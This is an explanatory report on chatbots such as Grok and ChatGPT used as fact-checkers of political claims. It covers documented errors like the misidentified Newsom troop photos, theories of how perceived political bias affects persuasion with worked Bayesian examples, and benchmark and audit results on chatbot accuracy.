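# Chatbots as fact-checkers of political claims: accuracy, effect on beliefs, and perceived political alignment

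## What it means to fact-check a political claim with a chatbot

Fact-checking means testing a public statement against the available evidence and publishing the result. Professional journalists do this at organisations such as PolitiFact and Snopes. Since 2025, many people have also asked chatbots to check claims. Chatbots are programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, that answer in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, which has learned from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. On the social network X, users can ask Grok publicly by typing "@grok is this true?" under a post, and its answer appears beneath the question. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, measured a median wait of 59 seconds for an answer in a sample from January and February 2026.

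One such exchange began on 9 June 2025, when Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, posted two photographs of soldiers asleep on a crowded floor. He wrote that President Trump had just sent these troops to Los Angeles without food, water or a place to sleep. Users tagged Grok to ask whether the pictures were real. One of Grok's replies said they were from the evacuation of Afghanistan in 2021, under President Biden. ChatGPT gave another user the same answer and cited an airport, a date and a military photo archive. Both chatbots were wrong. *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops* (Tuquero, 2025) established that the San Francisco Chronicle had published the photographs that same day. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* examined 434 replies that tagged Grok under Newsom's post and found that nearly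 68% of the requests sought either confirmation of the images or background on the deployment. Grok eventually reversed its answer, but two days later a user was still insisting that the photographs were from Afghanistan and complaining that Grok was "full of it".

### A newsroom's check and a chatbot's answer

PolitiFact checked the same photographs, and its article shows the usual order of work. The journalists first chose a claim, that Newsom had passed off old pictures as new. They then gathered evidence. Reverse image searches found no copy from before 9 June, and keyword and date searches of the archive ChatGPT had named found no match. Based on this evidence, PolitiFact gave the claim a verdict (a fact-checker's label for a claim) of "Pants on Fire", the lowest on its scale. It published the article on 10 June with its reasoning and a list of sources.

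The choice of claims strongly affects what readers see. Fact-checkers look for claims that are spreading and that they can check with the evidence and staff they have. In the programme that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ran with outside fact-checkers, the company suggested material and the fact-checkers picked from it by their own editorial standards. But PolitiFact described the programme as concentrating on claims that the evidence showed to be clearly misleading or false. Verdicts of "true" are therefore rare in professional work. Wack and Warren found that they made up 8% of verdicts on some 116,000 claims that 39 organisations had checked. Wisconsin Watch, which answers questions that readers send in, is an exception, and about 74% of its checks come out true. Wack and Warren do not claim to know which selection rule produces the low figure elsewhere, but the exception suggests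 that who chooses the claims matters a good deal.

With a chatbot, the user chooses which claim to check. The model can answer from patterns it learned in training, which stops at some date and so cannot cover recent events, or it can search the web and summarise what it finds. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built a research chatbot that searches. It could run several searches per question, with up to 25 results each, and then gave a label (true, false or unverifiable) and a short explanation with links. Grok's public replies are shorter, often under 450 characters according to Czopek (2025), and draw partly on other users' posts, which may be wrong. Only 30.4% of the Grok answers that Wack and Warren examined named a source or gave a link. Most of the rest referred to unspecified "reports" or searches, and about one in ten offered no support.

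The company behind a chatbot also sets something like an editorial policy through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every question. In July 2025 xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". When people use Grok to check news, that instruction amounts to a rule about which evidence counts. Czopek reports that xAI had made these instructions public, but people reading a two-sentence reply on X have no particular reason to look for them. They may well have a view of Grok's politics, since its owner, Elon Musk, promotes it as an alternative to chatbots he considers left-leaning.

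The last difference is that the user can argue back. A warning label on a post signals whether to believe it, and a reader who wants more has to leave the platform to find it. He et al. point out that a chatbot gives explanation and evidence on the same screen, with very little effort from the user, and takes follow-up questions. They add that this is true even when the evidence is incorrect. ChatGPT's invented archive entry for the Newsom photographs illustrates how persuasive wrong details can look.

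### Four uses

People use "AI fact-checking" for several rather different things, and a result about one does not automatically carry over to another.

The Newsom exchange was a verdict on request, in which someone who doubts a claim asks about it and gets a label with a sentence or two of reasons. The person asking may not hold a firm belief yet. On X the answer is public, so it also reaches bystanders and people who want to use it against the original poster. Wack and Warren classed about a quarter of the queries in their sample as rhetorical or as containing no question.

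In a dialogue, a person explains why they hold one of their own beliefs, and the chatbot argues against those reasons over several turns. Costello, Pennycook and Rand used this method in 2024 to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. A dialogue takes much more of the person's time and patience than a reply on X, and the belief is usually one they care about.

A platform can attach an automatic label or note to a post, so that everyone who scrolls past sees it without having to request it. *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (Hegemann, 2025) tested such labels by showing Republican respondents a simulated feed of posts that endorsed real statements by Donald Trump. Since July 2025, X has let developers' bots draft entries for Community Notes, a system in which users write notes on posts and X displays a note only if human raters who usually disagree with each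 other find it helpful.

Prebunking, as researchers often call advance warning, warns people about a falsehood before they encounter it. A week before an election, a chatbot might tell voters which false stories about ballot counting tend to circulate and why they are wrong. The chatbot has no post to check, and there may be no belief to correct. But a general warning about falsehoods risks making people suspicious of accurate reports too.

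### Why researchers and platforms turned to chatbots

The plainest reason to check a claim with a chatbot is speed. Of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample that users had asked Grok about, only 3.3% ever displayed a Community Note, and the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question. By then, most of a post's audience may already have seen it. Professional checking is also expensive because every claim takes skilled labour, and He and colleagues note that earlier attempts to automate it mostly failed on claims very different from the programs' training material. Language models with web search can handle a much wider range of claims. They can also tailor a correction (a verdict or argument meant to move a person's belief towards the evidence) to the user. A published article addresses the claim in the form the newsroom chose, whereas a chatbot can respond to the specific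 statistic or photograph that convinced the user.

Platforms have also retreated from paid human fact-checking. Under Meta's programme, when a fact-checker rated a post false or misleading, Meta showed it to fewer people and notified those who had already shared it. On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would drop its fact-checking partners, beginning in the United States, and adopt user-written notes like those on X. Two months later X made Grok free to all its users, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), and Indicator reported that "@grok is this true?" became the most common message users sent it. AFP's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) linked the platforms' cuts to human fact-checking with users' turn to chatbots. The timing is consistent with that link, but it doesn't show that the people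 now asking Grok on X are the ones who would once have relied on Meta's labels.

According to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026), Meta said on 9 September 2026 that it had begun testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. It said it hoped the notes would end the need for fact-checkers there, but gave no timeline. The Oversight Board (2026), which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, objected the next day that notes are not a direct replacement and often rely on fact-checkers' work.

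Meta defends Community Notes by saying that it now labels twice as many American posts a day through notes as it did through fact-checkers. That may be true, but the notes appear on different posts. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, checked Instagram posts that the news agency AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 and found notes on 3.0% of them, compared with 20.5% of the equivalent posts on X. The sample reflects one bureau's choice of claims, and Meta replies that its system is new. Still, 3% is very low for posts that professionals had already publicly debunked.

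The Board's objection also applies to chatbots. Chatbots that search for evidence on political claims often rely on professional fact-checks. He et al. told their chatbot to cite one or two of them whenever it could. If newsrooms do less of this work, chatbots will have less to draw on, especially for new claims that nobody else has looked into. For now the profession is surviving under strain. Jacobson (2026), in *At GlobalFact, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*, describes a conference preoccupied with money troubles and obstruction by governments.

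### What was already known about human fact-checks

Fact-checking already had a fairly encouraging record before chatbots began doing it. In the research that He and colleagues review, corrections by human fact-checkers usually move beliefs in the right direction among supporters of both parties, and they have some effect even on people who distrust fact-checkers. Backfire, in which people believe a falsehood more firmly after a correction, is uncommon, though it worried many early researchers. Some survey experiments did find that labels from Facebook and Twitter (now X) worked less well on Republicans. Detailed fact-checks tend to work better than bare labels, which is a point in favour of chatbots. But the effects of corrections are sometimes modest and can fade, so that a misperception goes on influencing people long after they have read the correction. Incorrect warning labels also lower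 people's trust in accurate content, an effect that researchers call tainted truth.

### Misperception in both directions, and discernment

A misperception is a factual belief at odds with the best available evidence. Rejecting a true claim is therefore a misperception too, and it is the kind that the chatbots encouraged in the Newsom case. It seems to be common. Wack and Warren cite a meta-analysis of 67 experimental articles in which people were worse at recognising true news than false news. In their own data, Grok rated 19,042 queried posts either true or false, and 51.4% of those verdicts were "true". Because Grok could be wrong, Wack and Warren put a sample of the posts to Perplexity, a rival chatbot built around web search. Where Perplexity reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of the "true" verdicts and 80% of the "false" ones. So roughly half of the posts that people questioned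 were probably accurate. Community Notes cannot help with those, because X's rules never display a note confirming that a post is right.

This is why it is not enough to ask whether a fact-checker lowers belief in false claims. The better measure is discernment, or how much more a person believes true claims than false ones:

discernment = average belief in true claims − average belief in false claims

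Suppose a group of people rate ten true and ten false political claims from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Before any fact-check, they give the true claims an average of 60 and the false ones an average of 40. The table compares two imaginary fact-checkers.

| | True claims | False claims | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| After a fact-checker who lowers belief in false claims only | 60 | 30 | 30 |
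| After a fact-checker who lowers belief in everything | 50 | 30 | 20 |

An experimenter who asked only about the false claims would record the same ten-point success for both fact-checkers, even though the second made people more sceptical without helping them tell which claims to believe. Hegemann makes the same point about behaviour on social media, where a label that put people off true and false posts alike would be a failure. Human interventions have had this problem too. According to Wack and Warren's summary, Hoes and colleagues found in 2024 that fact-checks, media-literacy lessons and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false information but also made factual information seem less credible.

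People's beliefs can become less accurate on average even when their discernment score doesn't change. In the example, they start 40 points away from the right answer on both true and false claims. After using the indiscriminate fact-checker, they are 50 points off on true claims and 30 points off on false ones. Their average error is still 40 points if they come across true and false claims equally often, but it rises to 48 if nine in ten of the political claims they come across are true.

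## Why a chatbot's perceived politics might matter: the theories

A chatbot can improve people's discernment only if they take its verdicts seriously, and a user who thinks the chatbot is on the other political side may not. Perceived alignment is the political side a user thinks a chatbot is on relative to their own, whether or not its answers actually lean that way. A chatbot is congruent if the user places it on their own side and incongruent if they place it on the other.

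Psychologists and political scientists had theories about how a message's source affects persuasion long before chatbots existed. Most of these theories imply that a chatbot will persuade users less if its politics seem to differ from theirs. The theories differ on why this happens, which kinds of answers lose the most influence, and whether users are making a mistake when they discount such a chatbot.

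### Credibility, persuasive intent and the machine

The oldest of these theories is source credibility, which Carl Hovland's group at Yale developed around 1950. Credibility has two parts, expertise (whether the source knows the answer) and trustworthiness (whether it will report honestly what it knows). A user could easily consider ChatGPT expert but not trustworthy.

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students articles on four current topics and varied the name printed at the end. An article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students considered trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1% considered trustworthy. Across the four topics, the share of opinions that moved towards the article, minus the share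 that moved away, was 23.0% for credible sources and 6.6% for the others. For the submarine article, it was 36% with Oppenheimer's name and zero with Pravda's. The overall difference was statistically significant, but the main analysis used only 61 students, so the figures for single topics are unreliable. On the future of cinemas, for example, a film-gossip columnist had slightly more effect than Fortune magazine.

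The students learned almost as much from sources they distrusted as from credible ones. On a quiz about the facts in the articles, they got 84.0% right after reading a credible source and 81.5% after reading a distrusted one. They learned what Pravda said but resisted being persuaded by it. A month later much of that resistance had faded, apparently because they no longer connected the content with its source. *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), a review of five decades of such research, concluded that credible sources generally persuade more, although credibility is a liability under some conditions.

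Applied to chatbots, the theory predicts that a correction will change people's beliefs less when they think the chatbot's politics differ from their own, because they trust the chatbot less. It also suggests that a test on the same day could overstate the lasting effect of this distrust, since people may remember the correction for longer than they remember its source.

According to Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's 1994 theory of persuasion knowledge, from consumer research, people learn how advertisers and others try to influence them, and they resist when they recognise an attempt. A chatbot that appears to be campaigning should therefore meet resistance even if the user doesn't know which party it favours. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested this by warning some Americans that chatbots can be prompted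 to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning named no party, and it cut attitude change by about half. Telling people which way the chatbot would argue made no detectable further difference. But the researchers had in fact instructed the chatbot to persuade, mostly on questions with reasonable arguments on both sides. It isn't clear that people would react the same way to a warning about a factual verdict.

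An opposing influence is the machine heuristic, communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar's name for the mental shortcut of assuming that machines are more objective and accurate than people. A program has no party membership or career to protect, so a person who dismisses journalists as partisan might accept the same verdict from a chatbot. On this theory, chatbots should do better than human fact-checkers among people who distrust the press, but lose this advantage once users start to see them as partisan. He and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Horne in which warning labels from an unspecified AI reduced trust more than labels from other sources did, among people with little trust in news organisations. That fits the theory, though it may reflect those people's low opinion of the alternatives more than any faith in machines. The advantage also may not last. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026),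 in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, note that prominent figures in both American parties have begun to question whether chatbots are neutral.

### Labels and reasons

Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, published in 1980, describes two ways of judging a message. In heuristic processing, people rely on a cue, such as who is speaking or a fact-checker's "false" label on a post. In systematic processing, they weigh the arguments, which they will do if the cue leaves them less confident than they want to be and the effort seems manageable.

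He and colleagues think chatbots may lead people to rely less on cues and more on reasons, because the effort people make depends on the setting. People tend to treat a conventional warning label as a cue and look no further, whereas a chatbot gives reasons with its verdict. Perceived politics should therefore matter most when the user sees only a verdict, and less when the user reads an explanation and can judge it on its merits. The prediction's weak point is its assumption that people will read reasons from a source they dislike with an open mind, when they could instead be looking for something to attack.

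### Partisan motivated reasoning

The theory of motivated reasoning holds that people's motives affect how they reason. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished the motive to be accurate from the motive to reach a particular conclusion, which later writers call a directional motive. Both affect which memories and rules of thumb a person uses to answer a question. A directional motive favours those most likely to lead to the desired answer. But in Kunda's account people can't believe whatever they like, because they also need a justification that seems reasonable.

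In the partisan version, loyalty to a party determines which conclusion people want to reach. The political scientists Milton Lodge and Charles Taber proposed that people then pay more attention to evidence that suits them, rate it as stronger, and examine unwelcome evidence more harshly, even coming up with arguments against it.

Suppose a Republican asks a chatbot about a claim that flatters Republicans, and it says the claim is false. If the user believes the chatbot leans left, that belief gives them the respectable excuse that Kunda's theory requires. The theory predicts that users will resist any correction that hurts their own side, and will resist more when the chatbot seems to belong to the out-party (the party they do not support or lean towards). It also predicts that resistance will take effort. A user who merely discounts a dubious source can do so quickly and silently, whereas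 a motivated user should argue, as people did in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment after reading that ChatGPT was biased against their party.

### Why discounting a biased source can be rational

Even someone with no partisan motive should give less weight to some verdicts from a source they think is biased. So if a chatbot is less persuasive to users who think its politics differ from theirs, that doesn't necessarily mean they are reasoning badly.

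Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. If a chatbot says "false", then

new odds = old odds × (how often it says "false" of true claims ÷ how often it says "false" of false claims)

Suppose a user thinks a claim that favours their party has a 70% chance of being true, which is odds of 70 to 30, or about 2.33. The user also thinks the chatbot is even-handed and fairly accurate, calling 90% of false claims and 10% of true ones "false". If the chatbot calls this claim "false", the odds are multiplied by 10/90 and fall to about 0.26, a probability of 21%.

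Now suppose the user thinks the chatbot is hostile to their party and says "false" of half of the true claims that favour the party. The verdict multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 50/90, and belief falls to 56%. The same verdict on the same claim is weaker evidence here because the user expected to hear "false" fairly often even if the claim was true.

A chatbot the user considers friendly has the opposite bias. It might call half of the party's false claims "false", but only 2% of the true ones. When it says "false", the odds that the claim is true fall by a factor of 25, and the user's belief in it drops to 9%. The table also shows what happens when each chatbot says "true", assuming that it always answers either "true" or "false".

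| How the user sees the chatbot | Says "false" of false claims | Says "false" of true claims | Belief after "false" | Belief after "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 90% | 10% | 21% | 95% |
| Hostile | 90% | 50% | 56% | 92% |
| Friendly | 50% | 2% | 9% | 82% |

The friendly chatbot makes more mistakes overall than the even-handed one, but its "false" verdicts are stronger evidence because it rarely calls a true claim false. *The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985) developed this idea in a model of politicians and their advisers. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied it to foreign policy. When an adviser who would normally favour a proposal opposes it, the leader learns something a neutral adviser could not have conveyed. The same applies when a party newspaper reports that its own minister has lied.

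The last column shows where the Bayesian account differs from a simple idea of credibility, in which trust is a single quantity and an incongruent chatbot loses influence whatever its verdict. In the table, the hostile chatbot loses most of its influence when its verdict is "false", but its "true" verdict still raises belief to 92%, well above the 82% that the friendly chatbot achieves. A Bayesian user discounts a verdict that fits the bias they expect from the source, and should give more weight to one that goes against it.

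Calvert also concluded that it can be rational to prefer advice from a source that shares one's leanings. In the example above, suppose the user will repost the claim if they think it more likely true than not. With no advice they repost it, and have a 70% chance of being right. Asking the hostile chatbot changes nothing, because even if it answers "false" they still think the claim 56% likely to be true, and repost it. Following the friendly chatbot raises their chance of being right to about 84%, which is a good reason to choose it over the hostile one, apart from comfort or laziness. The even-handed chatbot would raise that chance to 90%, but the user has to believe that it is even-handed.

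A user who rationally discounts what a chatbot says can still reach the wrong answer. If the chatbot is even-handed but the user thinks it hostile, their belief stops at 56% when the evidence warrants 21%. Bayes' rule doesn't correct this error, because it takes the user's opinion of the chatbot as given, even if someone misled them about it.

Even backfire can be rational. Suppose a user is 70% sure of a claim that favours their party, and thinks the chatbot labels 60% of such claims "false" when they are true but only 40% when they are false. If the chatbot labels this claim "false", the user should become about 78% sure that it is true. Such distrust of a fact-checker is extreme, but a person who considers it a propaganda outlet might feel it. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) studies a related case, in which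 negative information about a candidate strengthens a rational voter's support.

### Evidence that users can check for themselves

The model so far includes only the chatbot's verdict. Chatbots also give arguments and links, and a user can check some of these without trusting the chatbot. An argument may rest on arithmetic that the user can redo. A link to the San Francisco Chronicle's photographs of the sleeping troops would have been good evidence of when the photographs appeared, even from a chatbot the user distrusted.

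In the model, evidence like this has a separate effect on the odds. Suppose the hostile chatbot has lowered the user's belief in the claim to 56%, and the user then opens its link and finds an official record that they would be nine times as likely to find if the claim were false as if it were true. Their belief falls to about 13%, which is lower than the even-handed chatbot's verdict could bring it without a link.

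The independence is only partial, because a biased chatbot can link to real documents and leave out those that contradict its verdict. A suspicious user might reasonably discount the selection even after confirming each source. The user also has to open the link, and most of the Grok replies that Wack and Warren examined didn't have one. Without a link, the user has little to go on except the verdict and their opinion of Grok.

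### Telling rational discounting from motivated reasoning

A Bayesian and a motivated partisan can therefore react to an incongruent chatbot in the same way, but the reason for the reaction matters when trying to improve corrections. Evidence that the chatbot is fair, or sources users can check, should restore its influence if users are discounting it rationally, whereas users who are protecting their party may dismiss even proof of fairness.

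Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, explained what would count as evidence of partisan bias. Under Bayes' rule, Democrats and Republicans can begin with different beliefs and trust different sources. But the same information should affect two people equally if they are equally uncertain beforehand and consider the source equally credible. A difference that remains after matching people on both counts would be evidence of bias. Gerber and Green also showed that a Bayesian can find a piece of evidence unconvincing. If a dozen colleagues have described an employee as incompetent and one more praises him, it is sensible to suspect that the last one is mistaken. In their basic model, though, even unconvincing evidence should shift belief slightly toward the claim it supports, so no movement at all would be suspicious.

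Results can also depend on how researchers measure that movement. In a 1979 experiment, Lord and colleagues gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence, and each group reported becoming more convinced of its original view. Gerber and Green point out that Lord and colleagues had asked participants whether their opinions had changed. Miller and colleagues later measured opinions before and after, and found no polarisation.

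Most experiments on partisan sources do not meet Gerber and Green's conditions. One common design attributes the same message to the participant's own party or to the other, and treats any difference in response as motivated reasoning. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, object that the party name may also change how reliable participants expect the information to be, which would affect even a Bayesian's response. The same objection applies to an experiment that tells people a chatbot is left-wing or right-wing and then compares how much their beliefs change.

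Asking participants how reliable they think the chatbot is would help, but only if researchers ask before it gives its verdict, because the verdict can reasonably change their opinion of the chatbot. Suppose a user thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true and sees a 50% chance that the chatbot is biased against the claim's side rather than even-handed, with the error rates in the table. If the chatbot says "false", the user should, by Bayes' rule, raise their estimate of the chance of bias from 50% to 65%. A second user who also starts at 50% but thinks the claim is only 30% likely to be true should raise theirs to just 54%. The two now disagree about the chatbot although neither has a partisan motive, and to an observer the first would seem to have called it biased because its answer was unwelcome.

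Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoided this problem by using messages from which a Bayesian could learn nothing about the source. About 1,000 Americans answered numerical questions on subjects such as crime with figures they thought were equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was above or below their figure. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and participants had to judge which. Since they considered both messages equally likely to be true, neither should have made the source seem more honest. Yet they rated messages that favoured their party as 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source. The effect appeared on eight of nine political topics, and a repeat of the study a year later confirmed it.

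This is good evidence that partisan motives affect whom people trust, though the effect was moderate in size. It also complicates the distinction between the two explanations, because motive may partly shape the estimates a user enters into Bayes' rule, such as "this chatbot calls half of our true claims false". A user could reason correctly from those estimates and still be protecting their party.

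Thaler's messages were artificial, and other researchers have looked for tests that use more ordinary information. Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, gave some people a fact and asked for their view of a related political question. They gave others the same fact as a hypothetical and asked what their view would be then. People should have less reason to resist an unwelcome fact when it is only hypothetical. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, report that people changed their views less in response to the real facts than to the hypothetical ones, particularly when the facts were unfavourable. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, argues that a clean test has to manipulate the motivation itself and that nobody had yet done this.

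Little and Nunnari's own test relies on the order in which people receive information. A Bayesian should reach the same final belief whatever the order. But if learning which party backs a proposal makes people read the arguments with a bias, the endorsement should have more effect when it comes first. In their first experiment, which used real American ballot propositions, an endorsement from the participant's own party moved voting intentions more than twice as much as an argument in favour did. Its effect was the same whether it came before or after the arguments. People seem to have used the endorsement as information, with no sign that it distorted their reading of the arguments. A chatbot experiment could use the same design, revealing the chatbot's supposed politics to some users before they read its evidence and to others afterwards. An order effect would not prove motivated reasoning,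 since people also remember the first and last things they read better than those in the middle, but finding no order effect would be evidence against motivated reasoning.

In the second experiment, Little and Nunnari removed the parties and told participants to argue for or against a proposition. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. Among people who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Expecting to argue a side apparently biased how people read the information, whereas a party endorsement had not. If that carries over to chatbots, a long conversation in which users defend their own beliefs could provoke more motivated reasoning than a one-line verdict on a post. The heuristic-systematic model instead suggests that more explanation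 should make the chatbot's politics matter less.

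## Tests of accuracy: how often chatbots get political claims right

Researchers measure how accurately chatbots judge political claims in two main ways. In a benchmark, they have a model rate claims that professional fact-checkers have already rated, and count how often the ratings agree. In an audit, they ask public chatbots questions much as a user would, and grade the answers.

A benchmark can cover thousands of claims, and anyone can repeat it on a newer model. But most of the claims are old, and professional fact-checkers' verdicts on them are already online, so a model may have been trained on them or can look them up. In an audit, researchers can put last month's rumours to the chatbots people have on their phones. Grading answers by hand is slow, though, so audits tend to be small, and a company may have changed its chatbot by the time the results are published.

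### The PolitiFact benchmark

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, dating from July 2024 to March 2025, on 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and October 2024. Each model received a claim and the name of whoever made it, then chose one of PolitiFact's six labels (True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False or Pants on Fire) or answered "not enough information", which counted as a miss in the figures below.

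The table covers some of the models and gives the share of claims on which each chose the same label as PolitiFact. "Curated evidence" means summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, which the researchers added to the question.

| Model | No aid | Web search | Curated evidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 77% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 61% | 86% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 29% | 84% | 83% |
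| DeepSeek-V3 | 26% | not tested | 85% | not tested |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | not tested | 87% | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20% | not tested | 41% | not tested |

Of the unaided models in the first column, only o1 clearly did better than a program that answered "False" every time. Such a program would have matched or beaten most of the others, because PolitiFact rated 31% of these claims False.

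DeVerna and colleagues mainly report a different score, macro F1, which doesn't reward a model for favouring the commonest label. They first calculate two quantities for each label. Precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that match PolitiFact's, and recall is the share of PolitiFact's uses that the model found. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

and macro F1 is the plain average over the six labels. Answering "False" every time would score about 0.08. The standard models without aid scored between 0.14 and 0.32, so they knew something about the claims, but not much.

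Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, scored only 0.06 higher on average than their standard counterparts. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.38 against GPT-4o's 0.26, while the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored slightly lower than the standard version. This makes sense if the models' errors come from missing facts, because longer reasoning can't supply a fact such as how a senator voted.

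Web search raised GPT-4o's score from 0.26 to 0.76 but lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 0.32 to 0.27. Gemini included a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, which suggests that it rarely found or used anything relevant. Knowing that a chatbot has web search is therefore not enough to predict how well it checks claims.

### Why curated evidence helped most

Curated evidence raised macro F1 by 233% on average. To create this evidence, the researchers had an older model, GPT-3.5, summarise 24,451 PolitiFact articles. They stored each summary as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. For each claim, a program picked the three, six or nine summaries closest to it in meaning and added them to the question. When it picked six, they included the summary of PolitiFact's article on that claim 98% of the time.

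Each summary also ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so in nearly every case the model was given the correct label and only had to find the right summary and copy its last few words. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason over it. That may well be true, but this experiment can't establish it, because a model could score highly without weighing any evidence. Removing only the verdicts from the summaries would have been a much better test.

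Web search has a milder form of the same problem. When GPT-4o searched the web, 46% of its answers linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. Some of its improvement therefore came from looking up the answer, and the published scores don't show how much.

People constantly repeat old falsehoods, so a chatbot that finds a good fact-check and reports it accurately is useful. But the result mostly concerns claims that a newsroom has already fact-checked, and a high score on those is weak evidence of how well a chatbot would judge a new claim.

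The models in the table are also out of date. OpenAI had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 by spring 2026, and current models would probably do better without aid than those in the table. But the newer tests use different tasks, so their results can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

### Audits of public chatbots in 2026

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an audit by NPR, an American broadcaster, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and catalogues false stories. They chose 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story they wrote a neutral question (did this happen?) and a leading one that assumed the story was true (why did this happen?). In mid-July 2026 NewsGuard put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, with web access on. One story blamed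 Ukraine for damage to a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, every chatbot corrected the premise.

NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it opened with an accurate reply or a direct challenge to the premise, accurately analysed the premise or its sources somewhere, and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots met all three criteria about three-quarters of the time. The remaining answers either failed all three or were "muddled". Meta AI, for instance, told the testers that the French magazine Le Point had reported thousands of Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally, but the magazine had published no such story. In the sixth paragraph of its answer, Meta AI added that it could find no official confirmation.

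NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines. The chatbots had fewer complete failures than the first page of search results, where sometimes every relevant link repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above the links did worse than the links themselves, although Google's summaries debunked most of the stories. Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

This is a fairly good result for chatbots, but the sample is small. With 30 questions, a single answer moves a chatbot's score by more than three percentage points. All 15 stories were false, so a chatbot that called everything false would have scored 100%. The audit therefore doesn't test whether chatbots recognize true claims, although many of the posts that people ask Grok about are probably accurate.

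Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested chatbots on material that its staff were investigating. It recorded 39 major errors in five months, on subjects including wars, royal quarrels and AI-generated pictures (Full Fact, 2026). In one case, a chatbot accepted a faked image of a Ryanair window as real. Some errors continued after the charity had published a fact-check with the correct answer online. These examples show that 2026 models still make serious errors, and what those errors look like. But a count of errors can't be compared with NPR's percentages, and it doesn't show how likely a user is to encounter one.

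The charity's other project had less alarming results. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, covering topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many of the answers were reliable, and none repeated the central falsehood on the more sensitive civic questions. When the chatbots made errors, they gave old figures as current ones or described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. The answers could also change from one day to the next, which auditors would miss if they asked each question only once.

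Chatbots' answers about voting rules can be checked against official information, and a mistake could prevent someone from voting. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reported a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, just before the American midterm elections. In October, 14% of the answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had found comparable results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

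### Why audits disagree

Failure rates vary widely between these audits. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports a 90% chance that an answer about the 2026 midterms is materially flawed, whereas the voting test found 14% of answers wrong. Forum AI graded 12,542 answers from four chatbots, so chance can't explain the gap. But it counted an answer as flawed if it contained a factual error, leaned clearly towards one party or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet, so an answer could fail without containing a false statement. It also asked about the elections generally, while the voting test covered only logistics.

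The choice of claims matters just as much. NewsGuard picks provably false stories that are spreading at the time, often because someone is working to spread them. Google objected that NPR's questions were rare and unlike normal use. That objection is fair if the results are read as an error rate for everything people ask, but it is weaker for fact-checking, since people tend to ask about stories that are circulating.

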